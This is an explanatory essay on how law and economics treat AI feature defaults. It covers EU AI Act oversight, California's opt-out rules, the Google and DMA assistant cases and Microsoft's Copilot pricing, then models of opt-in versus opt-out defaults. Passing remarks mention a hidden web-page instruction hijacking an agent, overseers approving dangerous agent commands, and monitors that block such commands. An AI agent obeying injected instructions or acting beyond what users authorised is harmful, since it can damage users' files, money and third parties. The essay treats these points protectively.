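Few lawmakers have decided whether an AI feature must be on or off by default. Most of the relevant rules protect particular groups, such as employees who supervise an AI system, applicants it assesses or phone owners who would rather use a rival assistant. Someone outside these groups may have no legal right to an off switch.

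### The overseer's power to stop a system

Many of the requirements in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Some tools in these fields are exempt if they do only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date.

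Article 14 of the Act concerns human oversight. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be in a position to understand what the system can do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to:

- decide not to use the system in a given situation
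- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A loan officer could use each of these powers. She might decide not to run the credit-scoring system on a farmer whose whole income arrives in one month of the year. She might override another applicant's low score. If the system began to reject everyone from one town, she could stop it. The "safe state" matters more for systems that control equipment. A program that runs a city's water supply should not leave a valve half open when someone stops it.

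The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under Article 26, the deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, calls this a staffing obligation. A bank would breach it by assigning the task to a trainee who is not allowed to overrule the score, even if the software had a well-designed override button.

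When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date given in Agent Liability EU's guidance, but the EU postponed them that year through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

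Article 14 also requires that overseers be *able* to intervene, which doesn't ensure that they will. The professional testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment could have refused them all. The Act recognises this problem by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, but regulators will have to decide how to check that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but it would take an experiment to find out whether overseers press it in time.

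Most consumer assistants fall outside Article 14 because answering questions and drafting emails are not high-risk uses. But if an accounting firm in the EU used one of these assistants to rank job applicants, the system would become high-risk. The firm would also take on the provider's duties, because it would have changed the system's purpose.

### Refusing an automated decision

Article 14 does not give a stop button to the applicants a system assesses. In 2025, California's privacy agency completed regulations on automated decision-making that give people in that position a right to opt out. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

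The regulations cover "significant decisions", meaning those about financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Before a business uses automated technology to make one, it must tell the person what the technology is for and how to opt out. If the person opts out, the business must make the decision without the technology.

The right applies only if the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. A business avoids the rules if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Someone who approves sixty recommendations an hour without reading the files should not count, but an applicant would find it hard to prove that the reviewer had not read them.

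The business can also refuse an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Further exceptions cover some decisions about hiring, admissions, pay and the allocation of work, provided that the technology works as intended and does not discriminate unlawfully. A lender can therefore put every applicant through an automated system as long as it offers a proper appeal, but the human check then comes after a refusal, when applicants may already have lost the flat they wanted to buy.

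The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, starts from the opposite default. Under Article 22, an organisation may not make a decision solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that the article is a prohibition that applies even if the person does not object, although it is worded as a "right". The court also held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the result.

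Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and only 50 would fill in a form about automated decisions, whether to opt out or to consent. A Californian lender that offers the opt-out could decide the other 950 applications automatically, while a European lender that relied on consent could automate only 50. In practice the gap will be smaller, because the European lender can put the request for consent in the loan application, where everyone has to answer it, or argue that automation is necessary for the contract. In either case the applicant can contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. For many borrowers in both places, the practical protection may well be the same: human review after an automated refusal.

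### Paying for the default place on a phone

Nearly everyone with a phone has an assistant that somebody else picked. The main American case on such choices began with search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default.

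At the remedies hearing in April 2025, a Google executive testified that the company had begun making the same kind of deal for AI, paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones. Mehta therefore extended the remedies in September 2025 beyond search to the Gemini app and the older Google Assistant.

Google may not require a phone maker to install or promote Gemini to get the Play Store, Android's main app store. It also may not make payment for placing one of its apps depend on placing another, or stop a partner from offering a rival's AI product alongside its own. It may not use placement payments to bind a partner for more than a year at a time.

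Google can still pay to be the default. The US government had asked for a ban on such payments, but Mehta thought that losing the money could seriously harm phone makers and smaller browser companies. Mehta also declined to order choice screens. Evidence from web search suggests they would have changed little. The remedies therefore let companies compete to be the default, but the owner of a new phone still gets whichever assistant won. If Google outbids its rivals every year, the power button can keep opening Gemini indefinitely.

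Google appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington in January 2026, and the government and a group of states appealed in February. Google asked that the orders to share search data and results with rivals be paused during the appeal. It did not ask to pause the limits on its contracts.

Courts elsewhere have penalised similar agreements about search. In July 2026 the EU's highest court upheld a €4.1 billion fine over Google's agreements with Android phone makers (Horne, 2026, *Google loses final fight over $4.7 billion Android antitrust fine*). The Federal Court of Australia ordered Google to pay A$55 million over its understandings with the phone companies Telstra and Optus, whose contracts required them to use Google for every search access point on the Android phones they supplied. An agreement about which AI assistant a button opens would raise much the same question, although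 neither case concerned assistants.

### Calling up a rival on Android

An assistant that a phone owner installs may not be able to do everything the built-in one does. On Android, saying "Hey Google" wakes Gemini even when the screen is off, while rivals have had almost no access to this kind of activation. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Google to change this under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA imposes special duties on the largest digital platforms, including giving competitors the same access to an operating system's features as the platform's own services have.

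According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the decision covers 11 features in four groups:

| Group | What a rival assistant must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Invocation | Respond to a long press on the home button, or to its own spoken wake word |
| Context | Use data that apps store on the phone, live input from the microphone, camera and screen, and other clues to what the user needs |
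| Actions | Carry out tasks in other apps, operate an app in the background by imitating the user, and change settings such as screen brightness |
| Resources | Run in the background, use the AI models already on the phone, or install its own |

Google must provide all this free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers. It may not put access behind "unnecessarily cumbersome settings" or add friction for the user. Nor may it reserve the features for the default assistant. A user could keep Gemini as the default and still activate a rival by saying its name while driving.

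The European Commission's press release, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), says users will get the first changes "as of July 2027". Google must include the features in Android 18, the next major version, and the binding deadline is 1 August 2027. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

The proceedings could not end in a fine, because their purpose was to specify what Google must do. The result is still binding, and the Commission can open a separate case if Google ignores it.

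Google objects mainly on security grounds. It argues in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that other assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help vet them, and that the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without that check. This is a serious concern for an assistant that can read messages and operate a banking app, because an attacker who tricked it could do anything the owner had allowed it to do.

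The Commission's first safeguard is that an assistant needs the owner's consent before it can use a feature. Google may also require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards for five sensitive features: the three kinds of action on apps and settings, central access to apps' data, and the feature that anticipates what the user needs. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and start accepting applications on 1 May. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

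These safeguards answer much of Google's objection, but they have gaps. An assistant can get voice activation and live access to the microphone, camera and screen without a certificate, because these are not among the five features. It needs only the same user consent as Google's own services, and many people agree to such requests without much thought.

Competitors, by contrast, worry about Google's control over access. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that the five features are almost exactly the ones that would make a rival assistant attractive, and that Google has a large part in deciding who gets them. Google can certify assistants itself or approve outside bodies to do so. It can also suspend an assistant temporarily if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm. Some of the criteria are vague, such as being "adequately hardened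 against key agentic risks". In an earlier decision, the Commission refused to let Apple choose which outsiders could benefit. *Keeping the Gate* suggests that the Commission may see AI agents as riskier than the accessories in that case, such as headphones.

That explanation is plausible, and it makes the quality of the outside certifiers important. If Google rejects a small company's assistant for weak security, the company will need someone independent to judge whether the reason is genuine. The public will also see less of the process than the Commission first planned. Its draft would have made Google publish regular progress reports, but the final version requires it to publish only the last report on each feature unless the Commission asks for more.

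Apple (2026) also objected to the draft measures, warning that assistants that listen for a wake word can record people by accident. This risk grows with the number of assistants. If each one activated by accident once a fortnight, a phone with three of them listening would have 78 accidental activations a year instead of 26. The added risk would affect only people who install several assistants and let them listen. Apple also has its own interest in the matter, because the DMA imposes the same duty on the iPhone. Apple blamed that duty when it kept its new Siri off European iPhones.

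Google has challenged the decision at the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. The decision would let users set an assistant such as ChatGPT as their preferred one and summon it by voice, according to Sood (2026) in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*. An EU decision stays in force during such a challenge unless the court suspends it.

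Even if Google loses, phone makers can still preinstall apps, choose the defaults and charge companies for these placements. People who never think about their assistant will therefore keep the one they are given. A decision against Google should help people who tried a rival assistant and gave up because it couldn't hear them or act in their apps. It may also make rivals good enough that more people recommend them. A choice screen, by contrast, makes rivals easier to pick but doesn't improve them.

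### Copilot on the bill

In October 2024, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant in Australia to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family, its home subscriptions for Word, Excel and other office programs. The Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Customers whose subscriptions renewed automatically got Copilot and the higher price unless they took action.

A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft sent subscribers two emails and published a blog post, which allegedly told them they could either pay more or cancel. Subscribers could also switch to a "Classic" plan with the old features at the old price, but they could find it only by going to their account, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing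 to the next page.

Few people who want to keep a product will start to cancel it, especially if they use it for work or store family photos with it. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed the Classic plan to put more people on the more expensive one, and that this misled about 2.7 million customers. For every 10% of these customers who would have chosen Classic, Microsoft gained between A$10.8 million and A$13.5 million a year. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit, whichever is greater. If the court can't determine the benefit, the maximum can also exceed A$50 million.

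iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* reported that Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to Australian customers shortly after the ACCC filed the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), a July note from the law firm Maddocks, reported that Microsoft had nevertheless filed a defence against the claim, and that the dispute would depend partly on when silence during a sale is misleading. The court had not ruled by then.

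Two European authorities opened investigations in summer 2026. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) is examining whether Microsoft explained the change clearly and whether its communication unduly restricted consumers' freedom of choice. A separate concern is that Microsoft appears to have placed consumers on the more expensive plan by default unless they withdrew. Microsoft told reporters that it would cooperate (Calatayud, 2026).

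In Britain, customers got Copilot at no extra charge until their subscription ended. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the annual Personal plan then cost £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic. Those free months could have helped people decide whether Copilot was worth £25 a year, but only if they knew they would have a choice.

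The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, is investigating Microsoft's marketing of subscription plans. In *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA says it has made no finding and promises an update by the end of the year. It can impose penalties of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. Separate British rules against "subscription traps" should take effect in spring 2027.

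The Australian and British cases concern what Microsoft told people about the default. On this view, a company could lawfully move everyone to a more expensive plan if it clearly explained the cheaper one. Many people would probably still pay for Copilot without wanting it, because disclosing a default does little to weaken its effect and some customers never read the email. The Italian case comes closer to challenging the default itself. To protect inattentive customers, an authority would have to go further and require companies to get customers' consent before raising the price.

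### What the rules leave open

These laws affect all four decisions about an AI system, but each covers only some people or products.

| Decision | What the rules cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Google's American contracts may not keep rival assistants off a partner's phones. | A developer may withhold a product from a country or a group of users. |
| Enablement | Sellers must not mislead people about a paid AI feature. Some automated decisions need a legal ground or allow an opt-out. | A free assistant may be on by default and have no off switch. |
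| Invocation | Rival assistants get the home button and a wake word on Android in the EU. Overseers of high-risk systems may decide not to use them. | Ordinary apps may offer AI output that nobody requested. |
| Authorisation | Overseers of high-risk systems can override and stop them. Some people can have a human review a decision about them. | A consumer's agent need not ask before it acts. |

The missing switch in macOS 27 falls into one of these gaps. Apple Intelligence is not high-risk when it summarises someone's messages, and Mac owners pay no separate fee for it. The DMA requires the largest platforms to let people uninstall apps easily and change defaults that favour the platform's own services. However, it applies only to products the Commission has designated, which include the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. This may also be why Apple could offer Europeans its new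 Siri on Macs while withholding it from iPhones.

The DMA provides for a choice screen for virtual assistants, but only for designated ones. The Google services the Commission has designated include Search, Chrome and Android but no assistant. Someone setting up an Android phone in the EU can therefore expect to choose a search engine, but the phone maker chooses the assistant.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. The EU bans manipulative designs on online platforms such as Instagram, but not in office software. Privacy or wiretapping laws, which vary by place, may give people in a meeting the right to refuse a recording. Dana has little protection of this kind when her employer turns on the email assistant for everyone.

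The widest gap in the law concerns agents that act for consumers. If Dana's own agent deletes her files or emails the wrong person, it hasn't made a high-risk decision under the AI Act, and California's rules don't apply because no business has made a decision about her. European banks must verify many online payments with the customer, which may interrupt an unwanted purchase, but no similar requirement applies when an agent sends an email.

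## How should a default be chosen?

The law leaves most decisions about AI defaults to the companies that sell the products. Economists have worked out how to choose defaults mainly for pensions, where an employer must set a starting savings rate for staff with different needs.

### When to set a default and when to ask

A default works best when one setting suits nearly everyone, as a low-fee fund suits most people saving for retirement. Carroll and colleagues argue that it works less well when people need different things. A single parent who is short of cash and an older colleague with little saved should not save at the same rate, so their employer may do better to make each of them choose a rate.

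Procrastination complicates the choice of a default. In Carroll and colleagues' model, each employee has an ideal savings rate *s* and starts at the default *d*. Until she changes her rate, she loses an amount proportional to (*s* − *d*)² in every period. Changing it takes time, so it can be sensible to wait for a quiet week, but someone with present bias waits too long. If the default is 3%, an employee who wants to save 12% loses about twenty times as much each month as one who wants to save 5%, so she is likely to act quickly. The employee who wants 5% may put it off for years and lose more in total.

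The best arrangement in the model depends on how much people differ and how much they procrastinate:

- If they want similar things and procrastinate little, the default should be in the middle of what they want.
- If they want very different things and procrastinate only a little, it should be off-centre. An opt-in pension is an example, because a rate of zero suits people who can't afford to save and pushes keen savers to sign up at once.
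- If they procrastinate a lot, the employer should make them choose, even if they differ only slightly.

At the firm that Carroll and colleagues studied, requiring employees to choose whether to join the savings plan raised enrolment three months after hiring by 28 percentage points compared with opt-in. These employees immediately chose savings rates that employees under opt-in took up to thirty months to reach.

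Compulsory choice works only if people know what they want. Carroll and colleagues think employees know roughly how much they should save but much less about investment funds, so they suggest asking employees how much to save and setting a default for the funds. The accounting firm could likewise ask Dana whether she wants drafts from its email assistant and choose the security settings for her.

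Why people leave a setting alone also matters. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, point out that employees may behave as if changing a setting were very costly when they have only forgotten about it. Forcing them to choose imposes any real cost on everyone, but if the apparent cost is mostly a mistake, it does little harm and corrects many bad settings. In the pension data they used, compulsory choice was best if the real cost was below 8% of the apparent cost, or about $160 for the median employee. Choice data alone can't establish whether the real cost is below that threshold.

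Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudges, proposed the simpler rule of picking the default that the fewest people will leave. In *Optimal Default Options*, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020) show that versions of this rule come close to the best result when changing a setting takes little effort. With a wide range of settings, the rule can fail if people exaggerate that effort more than threefold. With only a few settings, such as on and off, the rule still works even if people exaggerate the effort greatly, though it should give more weight to those who find switching harder. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell suggest first requiring a trial group to choose, to find out what people want.

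### Better off by their own judgement

Thaler and Sunstein also proposed two conditions for an acceptable nudge. It should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves", a phrase from their 2008 book that Sunstein (2024) repeats. People must also be free "to opt out of undesirable arrangements", in a passage that the Cato Institute quotes. An AI feature that users cannot turn off fails the second condition, however useful it is.

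The first part is harder to apply when the default changes what people want. Sunstein suggests measuring people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people choose when they are required to choose. People may need to try an unfamiliar product before they count as informed. In the web search experiment, Google users were far more likely to choose Bing after being paid to try it. A company that asked only people who had never tried Bing would have concluded that almost nobody wanted it.

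The main objection to the test is that whoever sets the default has their own interests. Carroll and colleagues assume a "benign planner" who wants only what is best for employees, but a software company also wants revenue. *Imposing AI* lists two benefits companies get when people use their AI features: usage helps justify a higher price and makes the company look innovative. A company can get both benefits even if its users are no better off.

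A company can't answer the objection by citing low opt-out numbers. In Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's model, which Public Citizen's *Bar-Gill & Ben-Shahar Paper* summarises, consumers may keep a bad default on something technical that they rarely experience, because they don't know their own preferences well enough to object. The company could give a better answer by running the trial that Bernheim and Mueller Gastell suggest and publishing the results. If 70% of a random sample turned a feature off when they had to choose, the company would find it hard to claim that turning the feature on by default served everyone else.

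### A rule for people who will not attend

Choosing the default that the fewest people leave can go wrong because people often stay with defaults that harm them. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) studied low-income Americans in Medicare's drug insurance, whom the programme sometimes moves to a randomly chosen plan unless they pick one. Fewer than 10% opted out, although some people with badly matched plans cut their drug use by nearly 30%. People whose default plan suited them worst were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose their own plan than people whose default suited them best.

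This weakens the case for the off-centre default, which relies on a poor setting to make people act. A screen that makes people choose a setting before they can continue may still work. Where an employer or a software company can't use one, it should choose the default that is best for the people who will never check their settings.

Suppose a share *p* of those people would each gain *b* from having a feature on, and the rest would each lose *h*. The feature should be on only if

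*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*.

Suppose 90% of people would benefit from a feature, each gaining *b* = 1, and the rest would each lose *h* = 20. Turning it on produces an average gain of 0.9 per person and an average loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so it should be off by default, even though most people would benefit. If *h* is only 5, the average loss is 0.5 and the feature should be on. LookOut, the 1990s scheduling assistant, made this calculation for each email, whereas a default requires making it once for a whole population.

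The share of inattentive people, *i*, doesn't affect which side wins. Attentive people change a setting that doesn't suit them, so apart from the small effort of doing so, they end up equally well off under either default. For the population as a whole, the advantage of "on" over "off" is therefore

*i* × [*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *h*].

With *h* = 20, turning the feature on for 1,000 people leaves them 110 units worse off in total if 10% are inattentive, and 374 if 34% are. With *h* = 5, it leaves them better off by 40 and 136 units respectively. More inattention increases the benefit or harm of a given default but doesn't change which default is better.

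Inattention does affect whether asking people is worthwhile. Suppose answering a compulsory question costs each person *k* and everyone answers correctly. Asking is then better than the better default if *k* is less than *i* times the smaller of *p* × *b* and (1 − *p*) × *h*. In the example with *h* = 20, if *b* is worth $10 and 34% of people are inattentive, asking is worthwhile if it costs less than about $3 per person. If only 5% are inattentive, the limit falls to 45 cents.

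The values of *p*, *b* and *h* must describe the inattentive people, who may differ from everyone else. If only 70% of them would benefit, the feature with *h* = 5 should be off, because 0.7 is less than 1.5. However, in the Medicare study, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the variation in attention comes from the same people paying attention at some times and not at others. The people who ignore a setting this year may therefore be fairly similar to those who notice it.

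### What the rule leaves out

**Harm to third parties.** The rule includes only benefits and harms to users. The EFF, a digital rights group, warns that AI features built into a phone may lead people to accidentally share the text of a private message outside the chat app. The person who wrote the message then loses privacy. If each inattentive user with a feature on causes an average harm of *e* to other people, the feature should be on only if *p* × *b* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *h* + *e*. With *h* = 5, an *e* above 0.4 reverses the answer. Third parties can also benefit, as in Sunstein's example of a default that enrols households in green energy.

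**Irreversible acts.** Suppose *p* = 90%, *b* = 1, and *h* is equally likely to be 2 or 14. Turning the feature on gains 0.7 per person if *h* is 2 and loses 0.5 if *h* is 14, an average gain of 0.1. If the company can undo the harm, it can turn the feature on to learn which value is right. Otherwise, it should find out first and turn the feature on only if *h* is 2, for an average gain of 0.35, less whatever people lose while they wait.

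A feature that saves a user time this year may cause her to lose skills that she needs later. Her own judgement is a poor guide here, because she may not notice the loss. A two-week trial would also be too short to reveal it.

**Learning by trying.** A survey of people who have never used a feature may underestimate *p*, the share who would benefit from it. With *b* = 1 and *h* = 5, the feature should be off by default if *p* is 80% and on if it is 90%. A temporary trial followed by a compulsory choice, like the delayed choice screen for search engines, can show which figure is right. This method suits features where mistakes are easy to undo.

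### The case for opt-in

Consent is the usual argument for opt-in. Enzor-DeMeo, Mozilla's chief executive, writes that AI "should always be a choice for our users". On this view, a company that turns a feature on without asking wrongs people even if most of them end up liking it.

Another argument concerns surprise. People choose software partly for what it doesn't do, and a company that runs it online can change it for everybody overnight. *Imposing AI* was being written in Overleaf, an online editor, when Overleaf began to offer AI language suggestions. The researchers dismissed the suggestions, but asked how they could trust that they would still be able to in future. Meta's withdrawal of its Instagram image feature after three days suggests that surprising users can harm companies too.

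Under opt-out, users also have to refuse, often more than once. Vargas (2026), in *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*, complains that software which promises to understand people "still can't remember when we've said no". *Imposing AI* found that many apps let users refuse only by choosing "maybe later". Adobe Photoshop users who closed a pop-up about generative AI then got a second message suggesting the same feature.

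The best reply to the case for opt-in is that opt-in doesn't end the interruptions, because a company whose feature starts off has a strong incentive to keep asking people to turn it on. A columnist in The Irish Times (2025) had to deal with a large pop-up about two AI chat modes before reaching a transcript, and "had zero interest in either". A hurried click to get past such a screen is weak evidence of consent. Opt-in therefore also needs a rule that the company must remember a refusal. The same rule would make the argument against opt-out based on repeated refusals much weaker, but the arguments about consent and surprise would remain.

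### The case for opt-out

Supporters of opt-out defaults focus on people who would benefit from an option but never look for it. They argue that leaving these people alone doesn't respect their choice, because they haven't made one. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, compares nudges to GPS devices, "helping people to get where they want to go". In an earlier version of the Medicare study, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues concluded that the people they studied were "likely to benefit from paternalistic defaults".

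Protective features strengthen the case. Someone who doesn't know that a hidden instruction in a web page can hijack her agent won't look for a setting that guards against it. If the protection is opt-in, mostly people who already understand the danger will turn it on.

The best objection to opt-out defaults uses the same evidence. If people stay in a plan that cuts their use of medicines by almost a third, they will also stay with a bad AI feature, so their freedom to leave gives them little protection. An opt-out default is therefore only safe if whoever sets it can be trusted. A public programme meant to help people get their medicines is easier to trust than a company that earns more when people use its assistant. Companies can also call almost any feature protective, so they should have to show what harm it prevents and how often.

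If a feature could cause large, irreversible harm, few people would defend turning it on without asking. The two sides disagree most about small conveniences, where a reasonable compromise is to let a company turn a feature on if it tells people beforehand and keeps the feature off once they turn it off.

### Three cases

The table applies the rule to three features, with hypothetical amounts for one year.

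| | Who gains | Who loses | Gain against loss, per person | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing suggestion | 70% gain $10 | 30% lose $10 in distraction | $7 against $3 | On |
| Agent that can spend money without a limit | 95% gain $60 | 5% lose $2,000 | $57 against $100 | Off |
| Safety monitor | 1% avoid a loss of $2,000 | 99% lose $5 to false alarms | $20 against $4.95 | On |

**A writing suggestion** does little harm, and the user can delete it. The firm can often do better than simply turning suggestions on by default if it changes what triggers them. If a suggestion appeared only when Dana clicked a button, people who like suggestions might gain $8 instead of $10, while the others would lose $1 instead of $10. The net benefit would rise from $4 to $5.30 per person. Making everyone choose a setting for such a small feature would probably waste more time than it saved. For trainees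 who are still learning to write to clients, the firm might leave suggestions off.

**An agent that can spend money** should start with spending turned off. If a spending limit cut the worst loss to $100 and the gain to $40, the average gain would be $38 per person against an average loss of $5, so the default under the rule would be "on". Even so, the developer should ask first, because a refund may be impossible if the developer guesses wrong. The first time Dana tells the agent to buy something, she is already thinking about money, so she can't overlook the question and can choose a limit in a few seconds.

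A safety monitor, such as an automated check that blocks an agent's dangerous commands, should be on by default even though 99 people in 100 lose slightly from it in a given year. Most of them would presumably accept that loss if they knew the odds, as people accept the cost of fire insurance. But if the monitor also sent private messages to the employer, the 99% might lose $25 each. The average loss across everyone would then be $24.75, which exceeds the gain of $20. A monitor that reads only the agent's commands avoids much of that loss.

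Whether Dana should be able to turn the monitor off depends on whom it protects. If only her own files are at risk, she should be free to turn it off. If the agent can reach clients' records, turning off the monitor puts other people at risk, and the firm has good reason to require an administrator's agreement.

### Defaults that adapt or expire

Even a well-chosen default can stop suiting someone. An app can turn off suggestions that a user has dismissed twenty times in a row. It should be more careful about giving an agent more power after she has approved twenty of its requests in a row, since she may not have read them. A sensible rule is to reduce a feature automatically, with a notice, but to ask the user before extending it.

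Making settings expire helps when people forget about them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends periodically renewing consent to the use of personal data, because people tend to accept future drawbacks for present convenience. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that employers could require staff who have not joined the pension to choose again every year.

A reminder alone may not be enough. Carroll and colleagues looked at a survey about retirement saving sent to 1,503 employees who had not joined their pension plan. The 123 who answered must have thought about saving, yet 3.3% of them joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who did not answer. That 3.3% is only about four people, but there is no sign that thinking about the plan led people to join it.

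How often to ask depends on how fast people's needs change. Suppose each question costs a person *k*, a share *r* of users each month stop wanting the feature without turning it off, and each of them loses *h* a month until the next question. Asking every *T* months costs *k* / *T* + *r* × *h* × *T* / 2 per person per month on average, which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*k* / (*r* × *h*)).

If *k* is 50 cents, *r* is 2% and *h* is $1, the best interval is about seven months. For an agent that could cost a forgetful user $100 a month, the best interval is about three weeks. A hundredfold increase in harm justifies asking only ten times as often, because each question takes time to answer. If people begin to answer without reading, even every three weeks may be too often.

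An expiring setting also needs a default for people who don't answer. A spending permission should lapse, and a safety monitor should stay on. Stopping a scheduled summary that nobody has opened in three months is a safe guess, provided the user can restart it with one click.

People should have to choose again when an update changes what they agreed to, for example by letting a drafting assistant send emails or by sending their documents to another company. If such an update raises *h* from 5 to 20 in the earlier example, the default should change from on to off, and an old "yes" is no reason to leave the feature on. A faster model that does the same job doesn't require a new choice, because people who had to agree to every new model would soon stop reading what they were agreeing to.
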